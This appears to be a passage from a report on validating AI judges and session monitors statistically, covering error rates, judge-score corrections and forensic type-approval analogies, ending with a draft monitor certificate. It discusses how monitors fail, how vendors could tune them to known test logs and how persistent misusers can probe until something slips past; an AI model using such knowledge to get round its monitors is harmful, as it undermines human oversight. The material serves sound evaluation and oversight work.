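The flawed tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true number could be higher, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed. This helped them find correct solutions marked wrong, but wrong solutions marked correct would mostly be among the problems that models appeared to solve. Similarly, a developer who checked the release grader only where it reported harm would miss any harm it failed to report.

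### How many suspensions are right

Suppose tests show that the session monitor has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each month it correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 violations. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless sessions. Only 900 of its 1,899 suspensions are right, or 47%. This share is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × violations) / (sensitivity × violations + false-positive rate × harmless sessions)

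The result depends heavily on how common violations are, even if the monitor stays the same:

| Violations per 1,000,000 sessions | Correct suspensions | Wrong suspensions | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

If a vendor tested this monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless logs, 99.9% of its flags in that test would be right. That figure would be badly misleading for a customer whose logs are almost all harmless, because a much larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

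Now suppose the company requires at least 95% of suspensions to be right. For 900 correct suspensions it can allow only about 47 wrong ones, which is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 21,000. To show that the monitor meets this limit, the company can run it on harmless sessions and check for false flags. If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of seeing no false flags in n independent sessions is (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a test with no false flags shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). The company therefore needs about 63,000 harmless sessions with no false flags.

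If the test produces one false flag, the company needs about 100,000 sessions to support the same claim. Even a good monitor can fail the test. A monitor with half the permitted error rate would complete 63,000 sessions without a mistake only about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate about 74% of the time. The company therefore needs either a monitor much better than its limit or a larger test that allows a few mistakes.

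Sensitivity needs a confidence interval too. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 known violations, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. These samples are much smaller than 63,000 because the company is estimating a large proportion, not trying to rule out a very rare event.

A monitor whose flags are right 47% of the time may still be useful if a flag leads to something less severe than suspending a session. The company could hold the suspicious action and have an employee read the log, for a total of about 63 logs a day. The company should not suspend whole sessions based on these flags alone if it has promised customers that 95% of suspensions will be right.

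### Correcting the release grader's score

The release grader's judge marks 4% of the candidate model's answers harmful. Earlier tests put its sensitivity at 90% and its specificity at 98%. The 4% combines harmful answers that the judge caught with harmless ones that it marked by mistake:

share marked harmful = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

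true rate = (share marked harmful + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the release grader, the estimated share of answers that are actually harmful is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 2.3%. In 10,000 answers, the grader would mark 400 as harmful, of which about 205 really are, and would miss another 23 harmful answers.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and shows that an uncorrected score is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the release grader's judge, false positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of about 17%, so the uncorrected score overstates harm in any model with a lower true rate.

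The correction relies on estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which are themselves uncertain. If staff measured specificity on 500 harmless items, the uncertainty in specificity alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.6%. If the company set its limit at 3% beforehand, the test has not shown that the model meets it, even though the best estimate is 2.3%.

Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from the sample of answers, the labelled harmless items and the labelled harmful items. With 10,000 graded answers and sensitivity measured on 200 harmful items, the interval is about 0.8% to 3.7%, and about 90% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate. Grading more answers would therefore hardly narrow the interval, so it would be more useful to label more harmless items. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed labelling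 budget, which in this case works out to about 11 harmless items for each harmful one.

In simulations with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 labelled items, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values. A second test estimated how often people preferred each of six models in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes as labels. The correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to rank very different models, but not to show that a model meets a tight limit.

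Instead of using human labels to correct a judge's results, evaluators might get a more precise estimate by having people grade a random sample of the answers and using those grades alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Safety tests usually look for rare failures, where the correction has the least advantage.

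### Testing against a limit

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same relationship into a hypothesis test that gives the yes or no a release decision needs. The test starts by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the evidence against this is strong enough. Whoever runs the test chooses the acceptable risk of certifying an unsafe model, typically 5%.

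The test first converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the share of answers the judge marks as harmful. If exactly 3% of answers were harmful, the release grader's judge would mark 0.90 × 3% + 0.02 × 97%, or 4.64%, as harmful. The observed 4% is below that, but the test also subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the answers and in the judge's error rates. With 10,000 answers, 500 harmless items and 200 harmful ones, the threshold falls to about 3.6% and the model fails. If the company had labelled about 1,800 harmless items and measured the same error rates, the threshold would have been about 4% and the model would just have passed. More labelling can therefore change the decision even if the model stays the same, so a developer confident in its model has a good reason to pay for it.

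Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations, on two small models that classify toxic or hateful comments, and on a chat model's answers to safety-related requests. The rate of false certifications stayed at about the chosen 5%. The method recognised safe models more often than a test using only the human labels when the judge was good, but less often when the judge was poor. It also did much worse than an idealised version in which the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly, because the real method has to estimate those rates from a small labelled set.

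Feng and colleagues describe their limit on false certifications as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest exact methods for such cases. This caveat applies to a 3% limit on harmful answers, and even more to the session monitor's limit of 1 in 21,000, where the rule of three is safer.

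### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's overall score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades every answer, and people grade a random sample of the same answers. The method subtracts the people's average score on the sample from the judge's, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average over all answers. If the judge marked 4% of all answers harmful, and its rate on the sample was 1.7 percentage points higher than the people's, the estimated rate is 2.3%.

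A tuned version, PPI++, weights the judge's marks by how well they predict the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the plain version is more precise in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction, provided the judge is imperfect and the labelled cases are a random sample of the same population. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is as precise as any standard method can be.

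They then compared the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair. Only 10% of the comparisons had labels, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. The average width of the 90% intervals was 27 to 30 percentage points for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the plain version and 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The correction's intervals were so wide because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For half the combinations of judge and model pair, the two rates added up to only 1.14, so the correction multiplied any error in the judge's score by about seven.

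The release grader's judge is much better, and the differences are smaller. With 10,000 graded answers and 700 human labels, the approximate 95% intervals around the 2.3% estimate would be:

| How the company uses the 700 labels | Interval for the harmful rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with 500 harmless and 200 harmful items | 0.8% to 3.7% |
| People grade 700 random answers and the company ignores the judge | 1.2% to 3.4% |
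| Plain prediction-powered inference on 700 random answers | 1.1% to 3.4% |
| Tuned version (PPI++) on 700 random answers | 1.4% to 3.1% |

None of the methods shows the rate is below 3%. Plain prediction-powered inference is no better than ignoring the judge, because the judge's mistakes are about as common as harmful answers. The random sample would contain only about 16 harmful answers, so these intervals are rough.

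The choice also depends on where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the answers under test, so the company must pay for new labels whenever it tests a model. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse an older labelled set in which harm was more or less common than in the answers under test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with a true rate of 50% in the test set and 25% to 75% in the labelled set, the correction stayed unbiased while prediction-powered inference did not.

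That assumption is doubtful for a new model. Suppose the candidate's harmful answers are subtler than those in the labelled set, so the judge catches only 60% of them. If 4% of the candidate's answers are harmful, the judge will flag about 4.3% of all answers. A correction that still assumes 90% sensitivity will give an estimate of 2.6%, well below the limit. Fresh labels on the candidate's own answers would reveal the problem, so they are worth collecting before an important release. The same mismatch can develop after validation as a monitor's inputs change.

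*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to plan the number of human ratings such a design needs, which depends on the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and the squared correlation is 0.7, then 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings give the same precision. At least 60 human ratings would be needed however many judge ratings were added. Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of cases where the judge is less reliable. In an example with two equally large groups and squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, the cheapest design uses 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second.

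Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, at which each human label is worth about one and a half labels without the judge, and abandoning the judge if the figure is below about 0.2. The release grader's judge has a squared correlation of about 0.45. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared, but that advice is for comparing averages, and 30 random answers from the candidate model would probably include no harmful ones.

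### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers often justify an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, which is weak evidence when violations are rare, because nearly any system will then agree with people nearly all the time. The session monitor classifies 99.89% of sessions correctly, slightly less than the 99.90% that a monitor would get right by never suspending anyone.

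Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The monitor that never acts would score 0, but a biased judge can still score well. The release grader's judge has a kappa of about 0.64, which counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale, yet its raw score is nearly twice the true harmful rate. Kappa combines false positives and misses into one number, so it doesn't show which error is more common or how to correct for it.

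Correlation is even weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy, because a judge that always scores too harshly can still rank answers perfectly. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 language models with expert annotators on 1,994 answers to questions with known reference answers. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts, but only 27 of them also passed a stricter test of whether they agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (average kappa 0.801). Passing this test doesn't establish a judge's error rates on other tasks, such as recognising dangerous answers.

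Good agreement can hide mistakes when a developer compares two systems. Arawjo simulated studies in which two systems were equally good but the judge was biased, and counted how often a standard test at the 5% level falsely found a difference. For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90 on several standard measures. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa made false findings less common, but in one setting a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37% of the time. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

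A judge can agree closely with human labels and still rank two systems wrongly, as a constructed example shows. A student compares two versions of a feedback tool on 60 practice interviews, using a judge that gives higher scores to longer text. The newer version writes shorter feedback and is really 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge puts it 0.08 points behind. With 15 human labels for each version, the agreement score is a reassuring 0.83. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the same labels to correct the judge's estimate, puts the newer version 1.43 points ahead.

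### Disputed labels and shared errors

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. When experts disagree about what counts as harmful, the choice of label can matter more than the choice of statistical method. Suppose the release grader's judge flagged 10 of the 500 supposedly harmless items, and a second group of experts decides that five of those 10 are harmful. The judge's specificity rises from 98% to 99%, so fewer of its flags on the candidate model count as false alarms. Changing five of the 700 labels therefore raises the estimated harmful rate from 2.3% to about 3.4%, which is above the limit.

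Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared scores from three trained annotators with those from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations. In the telecom conversations, the human scores on two safety measures were about three to six times the judges' scores, but the efficiency scores were close. The annotators also differed among themselves. In one set of telecom conversations, their average counts of the turns an agent needed to recover from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. The study used average scores, so it doesn't show which conversations caused the differences, and its authors work for Sprinklr, which has a commercial interest in automated evaluation. Still, it suggests that a judge validated on general quality needs separate validation on safety.

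A company can reduce such disputes by defining harm more precisely and having several experts label each item independently. It should then calculate the result under each reasonable labelling of the items still in dispute. If the release grader passes the model under one labelling and fails it under another, the grader should abstain and people should decide.

Errors that the judge shares with the model it grades are harder to find. If a developer builds both from the same base model, the graded model might give dangerous chemistry advice that the judge also fails to recognise as dangerous. Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful answers, about 1% will get past both if their errors are independent, but up to 10% may get past both if they have learned to overlook the same kinds of answer.

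Human labels can expose a shared blind spot as long as the experts don't have it too. Experts who ask a related model to explain a difficult answer may adopt its mistake, and the judge will then appear correct. For answers that require specialist knowledge, the company should have at least some experts label without AI help, and include harmful answers that specialists wrote themselves.

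## How forensic instruments are approved to report without review

A company that has measured its monitor's error rates still has to decide whether they are low enough, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that they are. For some forensic instruments, a public authority makes that decision through type approval, which permits the use of a particular model, in a fixed configuration, for a stated purpose. Many countries require type approval for breath-alcohol devices and speed cameras.

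Rapid DNA is the closest precedent for AI evaluators because its software interprets data that trained analysts used to interpret. In a US police station, it can produce an arrested person's DNA profile, enter the profile in the national database and search it against unsolved crimes before an analyst reads it.

### How a Rapid DNA instrument works

An officer swabs the inside of a person's cheek and puts the swab in a cartridge preloaded with the necessary chemicals. The instrument extracts the DNA and copies short stretches of it from selected places, or loci. At each locus a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats, which determines the length of the stretch, varies from person to person. People inherit one version, or allele, from each parent, so most people have two different lengths at most loci. A DNA profile lists these lengths, and the US national database uses 20 core loci.

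The instrument then separates the copies by length, and a detector records them as peaks on a chart. Software converts each peak's position into a number of repeats by comparing it with a ladder, a set of fragments of known length. The RapidHIT ID instrument has only one channel for separating fragments, so it cannot run a ladder alongside the sample. According to *Optimization of DNA collection card workflows on the RapidHIT™ ID instrument*, it instead uses a library of ladders, each recorded under different running conditions.

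A Rapid DNA instrument uses an "expert system" to decide which peaks in the DNA data are real, a decision an analyst makes in a conventional laboratory. *Validation Guidelines for the Use of an Expert System with Forensic Samples* (2025) defines an expert system as software that, without human intervention, interprets DNA data from a single person under set quality rules and identifies data that breaks them. The guidelines come from SWGDAM, a working group of forensic scientists from US and Canadian laboratories.

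Typical rules follow from the biology. One person normally has at most two alleles at a locus, so a third peak suggests that the sample contains someone else's DNA or that something went wrong in the chemistry. A single peak is ambiguous because the person may have inherited alleles of the same length from both parents, or a second allele may have failed to show up, which analysts call dropout. The software therefore accepts a single peak only if it is so tall that a second allele would probably have been visible.

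SWGDAM's guidelines for laboratories that use expert systems on crime-scene samples exclude Rapid DNA instruments, but they clearly describe how to test this kind of software. The laboratory first sets the software's rules using at least 200 samples with known profiles, many of them deliberately bad. These include at least five mixtures of several people's DNA, five samples in which a whole locus is missing, and ten in which only one of two expected peaks appears. The laboratory then runs at least 500 different samples, typical of its ordinary work, and compares the software's conclusions with its staff's earlier ones. The software must do at least as well as the existing process, which is also the benchmark for aviation tools.

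The laboratory should also show that the software does not accept profiles that need human review. Flagging good profiles only wastes analysts' time. If the software wrongly accepted none of the 500 samples, the laboratory could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the software wrongly accepts fewer than about 0.6% of similar samples.

### From validation to routine use

The first approvals for fully automated use were for laboratories. Biometric Update's *NetBio’s DNAscan earns NDIS approval from the FBI* reported that in 2016 the FBI allowed accredited laboratories to upload profiles from the DNAscan instrument without manual interpretation or technical review. The Rapid DNA Act of 2017 authorised the FBI's director to issue standards for entering profiles directly from such instruments, so police could run them outside a laboratory. Forensic Magazine's *FBI Pilots Rapid DNA at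 Booking Stations, ID’s Challenges for Crime Scenes* reported that the FBI tried this in four states. The FBI used the results in writing rules that took effect in September 2020.

The FBI's *National Rapid DNA Booking Operational Procedures Manual* (2020) sets out the approval process. Any instrument, cartridge or expert system the FBI has not already approved must go through developmental validation, the extensive testing that establishes whether a new method works and where its limits are. DNAscan's validation study covered more than 2,000 samples. RapidHIT ID's covered over 1,100 cheek swabs at several sites, according to the manufacturer's announcement on Police1, *FBI approves Thermo Fisher Scientific’s Rapid DNA Solution for National DNA Index*. An FBI-designated panel reviews the evidence and can ask for more. The FBI lists the approved systems on its public website.

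For police use, the manufacturer must also document safeguards. For example, the instrument must be able to prevent runs with unapproved cartridges, and the manufacturer must explain how the system or the police track expiry dates, delete DNA data and restrict who can log in.

Besides an approved instrument, each state needs an "authority to operate" from the FBI. To get one, the state must have a law that allows police to collect and analyse DNA at the time of arrest without a further step, such as a court finding of probable cause. It must also submit its training requirements, procedures, agreements with the police and audit plan. Each police agency then applies to the state and takes part in a test of the instrument and its network connections.

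Police staff rather than scientists operate the instruments. The FBI's *Standards for the Operation of Rapid DNA Booking Systems by Law Enforcement* (2020) requires them to pass a certification test, which covers what to do when the instrument reports an error or gives no result. Staff must also run performance checks after installation, repairs, long idle periods and power cuts, and before using a new batch of cartridges. In each check, the instrument must read a known DNA sample correctly before anyone uses it on an arrested person. For a new batch, someone must also run a blank sample to detect contamination.

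A team chosen by the state audits each police agency every calendar year, with 6 to 18 months between audits. The FBI inspects the state's programme during its first year and at least once every three years after that. The FBI can enforce all these rules because it runs the national database, and profiles that police produce in breach of the standards are not eligible for it.

In conformity assessment terms, the FBI's approval is closer to a second-party assessment than a third-party one, because the FBI wants to use the profiles. It therefore has reason to care about their quality, but also to want more of them.

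### What approval fixes

Once the FBI has approved a booking system, the manufacturer must apply to the FBI again before changing the instrument, the chemicals or their concentrations, the expert system's settings, or any other software parameter. This prevents a manufacturer from, for instance, loosening the rule on peak heights on its own to make its instrument report more profiles.

The list of approved systems also specifies versions. In May 2026 it included versions 1.0 and 1.01 of the ANDE 6C Series G, and versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1.2 of the RapidHIT ID booking system, according to the FBI's *Guide to All Things Rapid DNA* (2026). The earlier laboratory approval of RapidHIT ID specified the instrument, the typing kit, the cartridge, version 1.3 of the instrument's software and version 1.0 of its expert system.

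Early tests by NIST illustrate why the exact version matters. NIST asked laboratories to run prototype instruments on cheek swabs in 2013 and again in 2014, and counted how often the software correctly identified the 13 loci that the database then used. *2018 Rapid DNA Maturity Assessment* (Romsos and Vallone, 2018) reports that the success rate fell from 88.3% of 350 swabs to 76.1% of 280, after many changes to the hardware and software. The changes may not have caused the drop, because more laboratories took part in the second test. But a buyer would have been wrong to assume that the newer version performed at least as well as the older one.

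Approval also limits which samples an instrument may process. The 2020 rules cover only cheek swabs from people legally required to give them, mostly at arrest. These swabs normally contain plenty of DNA from one known person. According to the FBI's guide, booking instruments cannot run other kinds of cartridge, so the restriction does not depend only on officers following instructions.

### No result and a wrong result

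NIST's 2018 assessment tested 12 instruments of three types with 240 cheek swabs. Only one type, the ANDE 6C, was then approved for automated reading, and it gave a complete and correct profile at the 20 core loci for 85 of 100 swabs. When people interpreted the data from all three types, they got complete and correct profiles for 217 of 240 swabs, or 90%.

The five-point difference between the automated and manual rates may not be due to human review, because the two rates come from different sets of instruments. The difference could also be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the automated rate runs from about 77% to 91%. The published version, *Results of the 2018 Rapid DNA Maturity Assessment* (Romsos, French and colleagues, 2020), reports an automated rate of 80% when success means a result at every locus that the instrument attempts, while the manual rate remains 90%. This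 larger difference is better evidence that review recovers some incomplete profiles, though the two rates still come from different instruments.

Manual review left 23 failures unresolved. Nine involved unexplained instrument faults, two were data transfer failures, ten had only partial profiles, and two were missing a single locus. Success rates ranged from 60% to 100%, apparently between instruments, so the average for a type of instrument may be a poor guide to how a particular machine performs.

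The 85% figure counts abstentions as failures. All 85 profiles that the instrument reported were right, and it produced no profile file for the other 15 swabs, which is less alarming than reporting wrong profiles. *Fully integrated, fully automated generation of short tandem repeat profiles* attributes the typical failures of an early prototype to blocked channels, which stopped the copying or separation of DNA and so left the software with no data to misread.

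Other studies of the ANDE 6C also let us examine the two kinds of failure separately. *FlexPlex27* and *Comparative Analysis of ANDE 6C Rapid DNA Analysis System and Traditional Methods* compared its profiles with those from conventional laboratory methods.

| Study | How often the instrument gave a result | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Romsos and Vallone, automated reading | 85 of 100 swabs | None in 85 profiles |
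| *FlexPlex27* | 93% of first runs, for the core loci | None in 204 profiles, for the core loci |
| *Comparative Analysis* | 97% of samples | 2 of about 2,800 markers |

These results are good, but the samples are small for an instrument that police might use on hundreds of thousands of people. By the rule of three, 204 profiles without an error show only that fewer than about 1.5% of profiles contain one. *FlexPlex27* also reports 4,080 correct loci, but loci from the same run are not independent, because a contaminated cartridge could spoil all 20 at once.

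The two failures also have different consequences. When the instrument gives no result, police take a second swab or send one to a laboratory, and the FBI's guide tells them to expect this for 10–15% of people. A wrong profile would stay in the database, which held 6.4 million arrestee profiles and nearly 1.5 million crime-scene profiles in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *FBI clears 1.8 million sample DNA backlog*. The system immediately searches each new arrestee's profile against a special index of unsolved murders, sexual assaults, kidnappings and terrorism cases, and searches it against the remaining crime-scene profiles within 24 hours. A match in the special index automatically alerts the officers holding the person and the investigators of the unsolved crime.

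A misread locus is more likely to hide a true match than to create a false one, because a false match would also require agreement at the other loci. A swapped swab is more dangerous for an innocent person, because the instrument would read it correctly and the system would attach an accurate profile to the wrong name. Validation studies of the instrument could not detect this error, so the FBI's standards require police to confirm the person's identity by fingerprint or another biometric when they take the sample. Police must also link the person's record to the swab before it enters the instrument.

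Similarly, anyone buying a session monitor should ask how often it abstains and how often it is wrong when it gives a verdict. If the vendor combines these into a single "success rate", a monitor that often abstains can look the same as one that is often wrong.

### Why analysts still review crime-scene samples

Crime-scene samples are usually harder to read than cheek swabs, and it may be impossible to collect a second one. According to FBI slides from ISHI (2023), a conference on human identification, more than half of the crime-scene samples that laboratories analyse are mixtures of DNA from more than one person. Others contain little DNA or DNA in poor condition. Cheek swabs are easy to check because a locus should have at most two peaks, but with crime-scene samples this rule mainly serves to reject them.

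Rapid DNA instruments are also less sensitive than ordinary laboratory methods. According to the FBI's guide, they can require several nanograms of DNA and are more likely to miss alleles, which makes mixtures difficult to interpret. The Texas Department of Public Safety (Texas DPS, 2022) gives a drop of blood where a burglar broke in as an example of a suitable sample, and considers traces left by touch unsuitable.

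The FBI's rules for crime-scene samples took effect in July 2025, but by 1 May 2026 the FBI had not approved any cartridge for those samples. It has since approved the first, Thermo Fisher's RapidINTEL Plus, for use on the RapidHIT ID. In *FBI Approves Rapid DNA Workflow for CODIS*, Nott lists mixtures, badly degraded remains, touch DNA and partial profiles among the samples that are less likely to qualify.

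A qualified analyst must still interpret and review every profile before anyone uploads it or searches the database with it. The instrument must operate under the accreditation of a laboratory that participates in the database, even if the instrument is in a police building. That laboratory must also have validated its own use of the cartridge. The FBI says more work is needed before it can approve automated interpretation, even for crime-scene samples from a single person.

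Police can still get results much sooner with this review in place. The sheriff's office in Marion County, Florida, joined a state programme on 17 July 2026. It processed its first two pieces of evidence the following Monday, and one had produced a potential match by Tuesday. The office had previously waited an average of 170 days for DNA results in violent cases and 466 days in others, according to WFTV's *Marion County reports first nationwide rapid DNA forensic match* (2026). Analysts reading peaks presumably accounted for less than half of that wait, so automating the laboratory work can save a lot of time even if a person makes the final judgement.

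The same model of instrument can therefore report without review on a cheek swab but not on a bloodstain. A company could likewise let the session monitor suspend sessions on its own when an agent sends a known password file to an outside server, but have an employee decide when the evidence is an ambiguous series of commands.

### Breath-alcohol devices

A breath-alcohol device measures one quantity, the concentration of alcohol in a person's breath. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes model specifications for devices whose readings serve as evidence, and a conforming products list of devices that meet them. Testers check a device's readings against simulated breath with known concentrations of alcohol. They also check that it reads close to zero on alcohol-free samples and does not register acetone, which the body can produce naturally, as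 alcohol. Further tests vary the temperature and power supply and subject the device to vibration. States approve devices for their own police, and many rely on the list, though it does not bind them.

Recommendation R 126 of the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that drafts regulations for measuring instruments, is the international model for such rules. It sets maximum permissible errors, the largest allowed differences between a reading and the known true value. In the 2012 edition, the limit for type approval is 0.020 milligrams of alcohol per litre of breath or 5% of the true value, whichever is greater. For devices already in service, it is 0.030 milligrams or 7.5%.

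Germany's general limit for drivers is 0.25 milligrams per litre. At that concentration, R 126 would allow a new device to read from 0.23 to 0.27, and one in service from 0.22 to 0.28. A driver exactly at the limit could therefore get a reading above it from a device that meets the specification.

Countries handle measurement error in breath tests differently. British law requires two breath samples and uses the lower reading. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2001 that courts need not make a general deduction from the readings of approved and properly verified devices, because the legislature had already allowed for measurement error when it set the limit. Either approach can protect drivers, but the German one works only if the legislature knew how accurate the devices would be.

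The test procedure also guards against wrong results. Operators normally wait before a breath-alcohol test so that alcohol left in the mouth can disperse, and the device can withhold a result if the person blows too little air or if two samples differ too much. Type approval covers the model, so it cannot rule out that a particular device is inaccurate because a technician calibrated it badly.

### Speed cameras and the tolerance deduction

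Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, examines new types of speed camera. It checks the technical design and compares the camera's readings with those of an independent reference system, including in real traffic. Traffic is a harder test than a laboratory simulation, because vehicles overtake each other and reflect signals in unexpected ways. A camera should discard any measurement that can't be reliably matched to a vehicle. Verification authorities then check individual cameras, since PTB's examination covers only the type.

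The permissible error for ordinary German speed cameras is 3 km/h up to 100 km/h and 3% above that. The authorities deduct this amount from every reading. A reading of 62 km/h becomes 59, and a reading of 200 becomes 194. The penalty depends on the reduced figure, so the deduction affects drivers far above the limit as well as those close to it.

Suppose the limit is 50 km/h. A driver doing exactly 50 could get a reading of at most 53 from a camera within its permissible error, and the deduction brings this back to 50. A driver who obeys the limit gets a fine only if the camera's error is larger than permitted. Some speeding goes unpunished, because a driver doing 56 might get a reading of 53, which the deduction also reduces to 50.

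Deducting a margin from the measured speed reduces false positives but increases misses, so someone has to decide who should get the benefit of the doubt. In speeding cases the driver gets it, because a fine requires proof. Feng and colleagues' test also subtracts a margin, but when the release grader uses it, the public gets the benefit of the doubt. The company could require the session monitor's misuse score to be well above the threshold before suspending a customer, as long as it has measured how much the scores vary.

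A deduction can only cover errors of a known size. If a camera assigns one car's speed to another, deducting 3 km/h does not help. The same is true when a session monitor misclassifies what an agent was doing, because that error has no natural upper limit.

In Great Britain, the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988 allows readings from prescribed speed cameras as evidence only if the government has approved that type of camera and the police have met the conditions of its approval. Many fixed cameras also take two photographs a known time apart, and painted lines on the road show how far the car moved between them. The photographs and lines give a second estimate of the car's speed that does not depend on the camera's radar.

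British police do not deduct a fixed amount from the recorded speed. Their national guidance suggests acting from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Drivers have no legal right to this margin, so an officer can act at a lower speed. If a camera records a driver at 45 mph, the penalty is based on 45, whereas the German method would reduce the figure first.

### What makes these approvals possible

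Speed, alcohol concentration and the length of a DNA fragment are physical quantities whose values don't depend on anyone's opinion, so an authority can set a maximum permissible error for an instrument, and anyone with the right equipment can check whether the instrument stays within it. Misuse of an AI agent has no unit of measurement, and two experts may disagree about whether a session was misuse without either having made a measurement error.

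Testers can also check forensic instruments against known references: gas with a certified alcohol concentration, DNA with a known profile, or an independent measurement of a car's speed. They can use the same kinds of reference repeatedly and in different laboratories. A manufacturer gains little from knowing which concentrations the testers will use, unless it deliberately builds the device to behave differently under test. Labelled logs are the nearest equivalent for the session monitor, but they lose much of their value once the vendor has seen them and can tune the monitor to them.

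Forensic instruments also receive a narrow range of inputs. Operators collect cheek swabs and breath samples under a fixed procedure, and an arrested person has few ways to disguise their DNA. An AI company's customers, by contrast, choose what to give their agents, and customers who want to misuse the agents can keep trying until something gets past the monitor. An approval based on last year's attempts may not cover this year's, even if the monitor has not changed.

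Finally, the authority can freeze the design. A DNA cartridge's chemistry can stay the same for years, and the manufacturer can wait for approval before it sells a new version. But a company that buys its session monitor as a service might not know when the vendor has replaced the underlying model. If the company insisted on the old version, its monitor could miss newer kinds of misuse.

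## Approving an AI evaluator or monitor, and deciding when approval lapses

Existing schemes for testing AI products stop short of type approval. A company that wanted its session monitor to suspend customers under an approval like a speed camera's would have to work out with a certifier what the approval should cover. The certificate would have to describe the monitor precisely enough for an inspector to check whether the company was still running the version that passed.

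### A certificate for the session monitor

| Field | What the certifier would state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Suspending a running agent session for suspected misuse; not closing accounts or assessing employees |
| Permitted inputs | Complete session logs in the company's own format, up to 12 hours long |
| Languages and user groups | English sessions only; an employee must confirm any suspension in another language or of a customer registered for security testing |
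| Model version | A dated version of a named model from a named provider, with its context length, numerical precision and other settings |
| Prompt | The exact instructions, identified by a hash (a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits it) |
| Threshold | A misuse score of 90 out of 100 |
| Tools | The log and a list of known malicious servers; no web search |
| Error limits | Suspends fewer than 1 in 21,000 harmless sessions and catches at least 85% of the violations in the test collection, both at 95% confidence |
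| Abstention | For a score of 70 to 89, an incomplete log or a provider fault, holds the latest action and passes the log to an employee; at most 0.2% of sessions |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if anything above changes outside the agreed rules |

The error limits apply only to the groups in the test, so adding Spanish would take another 63,000 harmless Spanish sessions without a mistake. If the company had only 5,000 Spanish sessions, a perfect result would support a limit of about 1 in 1,700, which is far too weak for automatic suspension.

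The certifier can't promise what share of suspensions will be right, because that depends on how often the company's customers commit violations. For a monitor exactly at these limits, about 95% of suspensions would be right if a million sessions included 1,000 violations, but only about 64% if they included 100. The certificate could give both figures, so that a buyer with unusually honest customers knows to expect a larger share of wrong suspensions.

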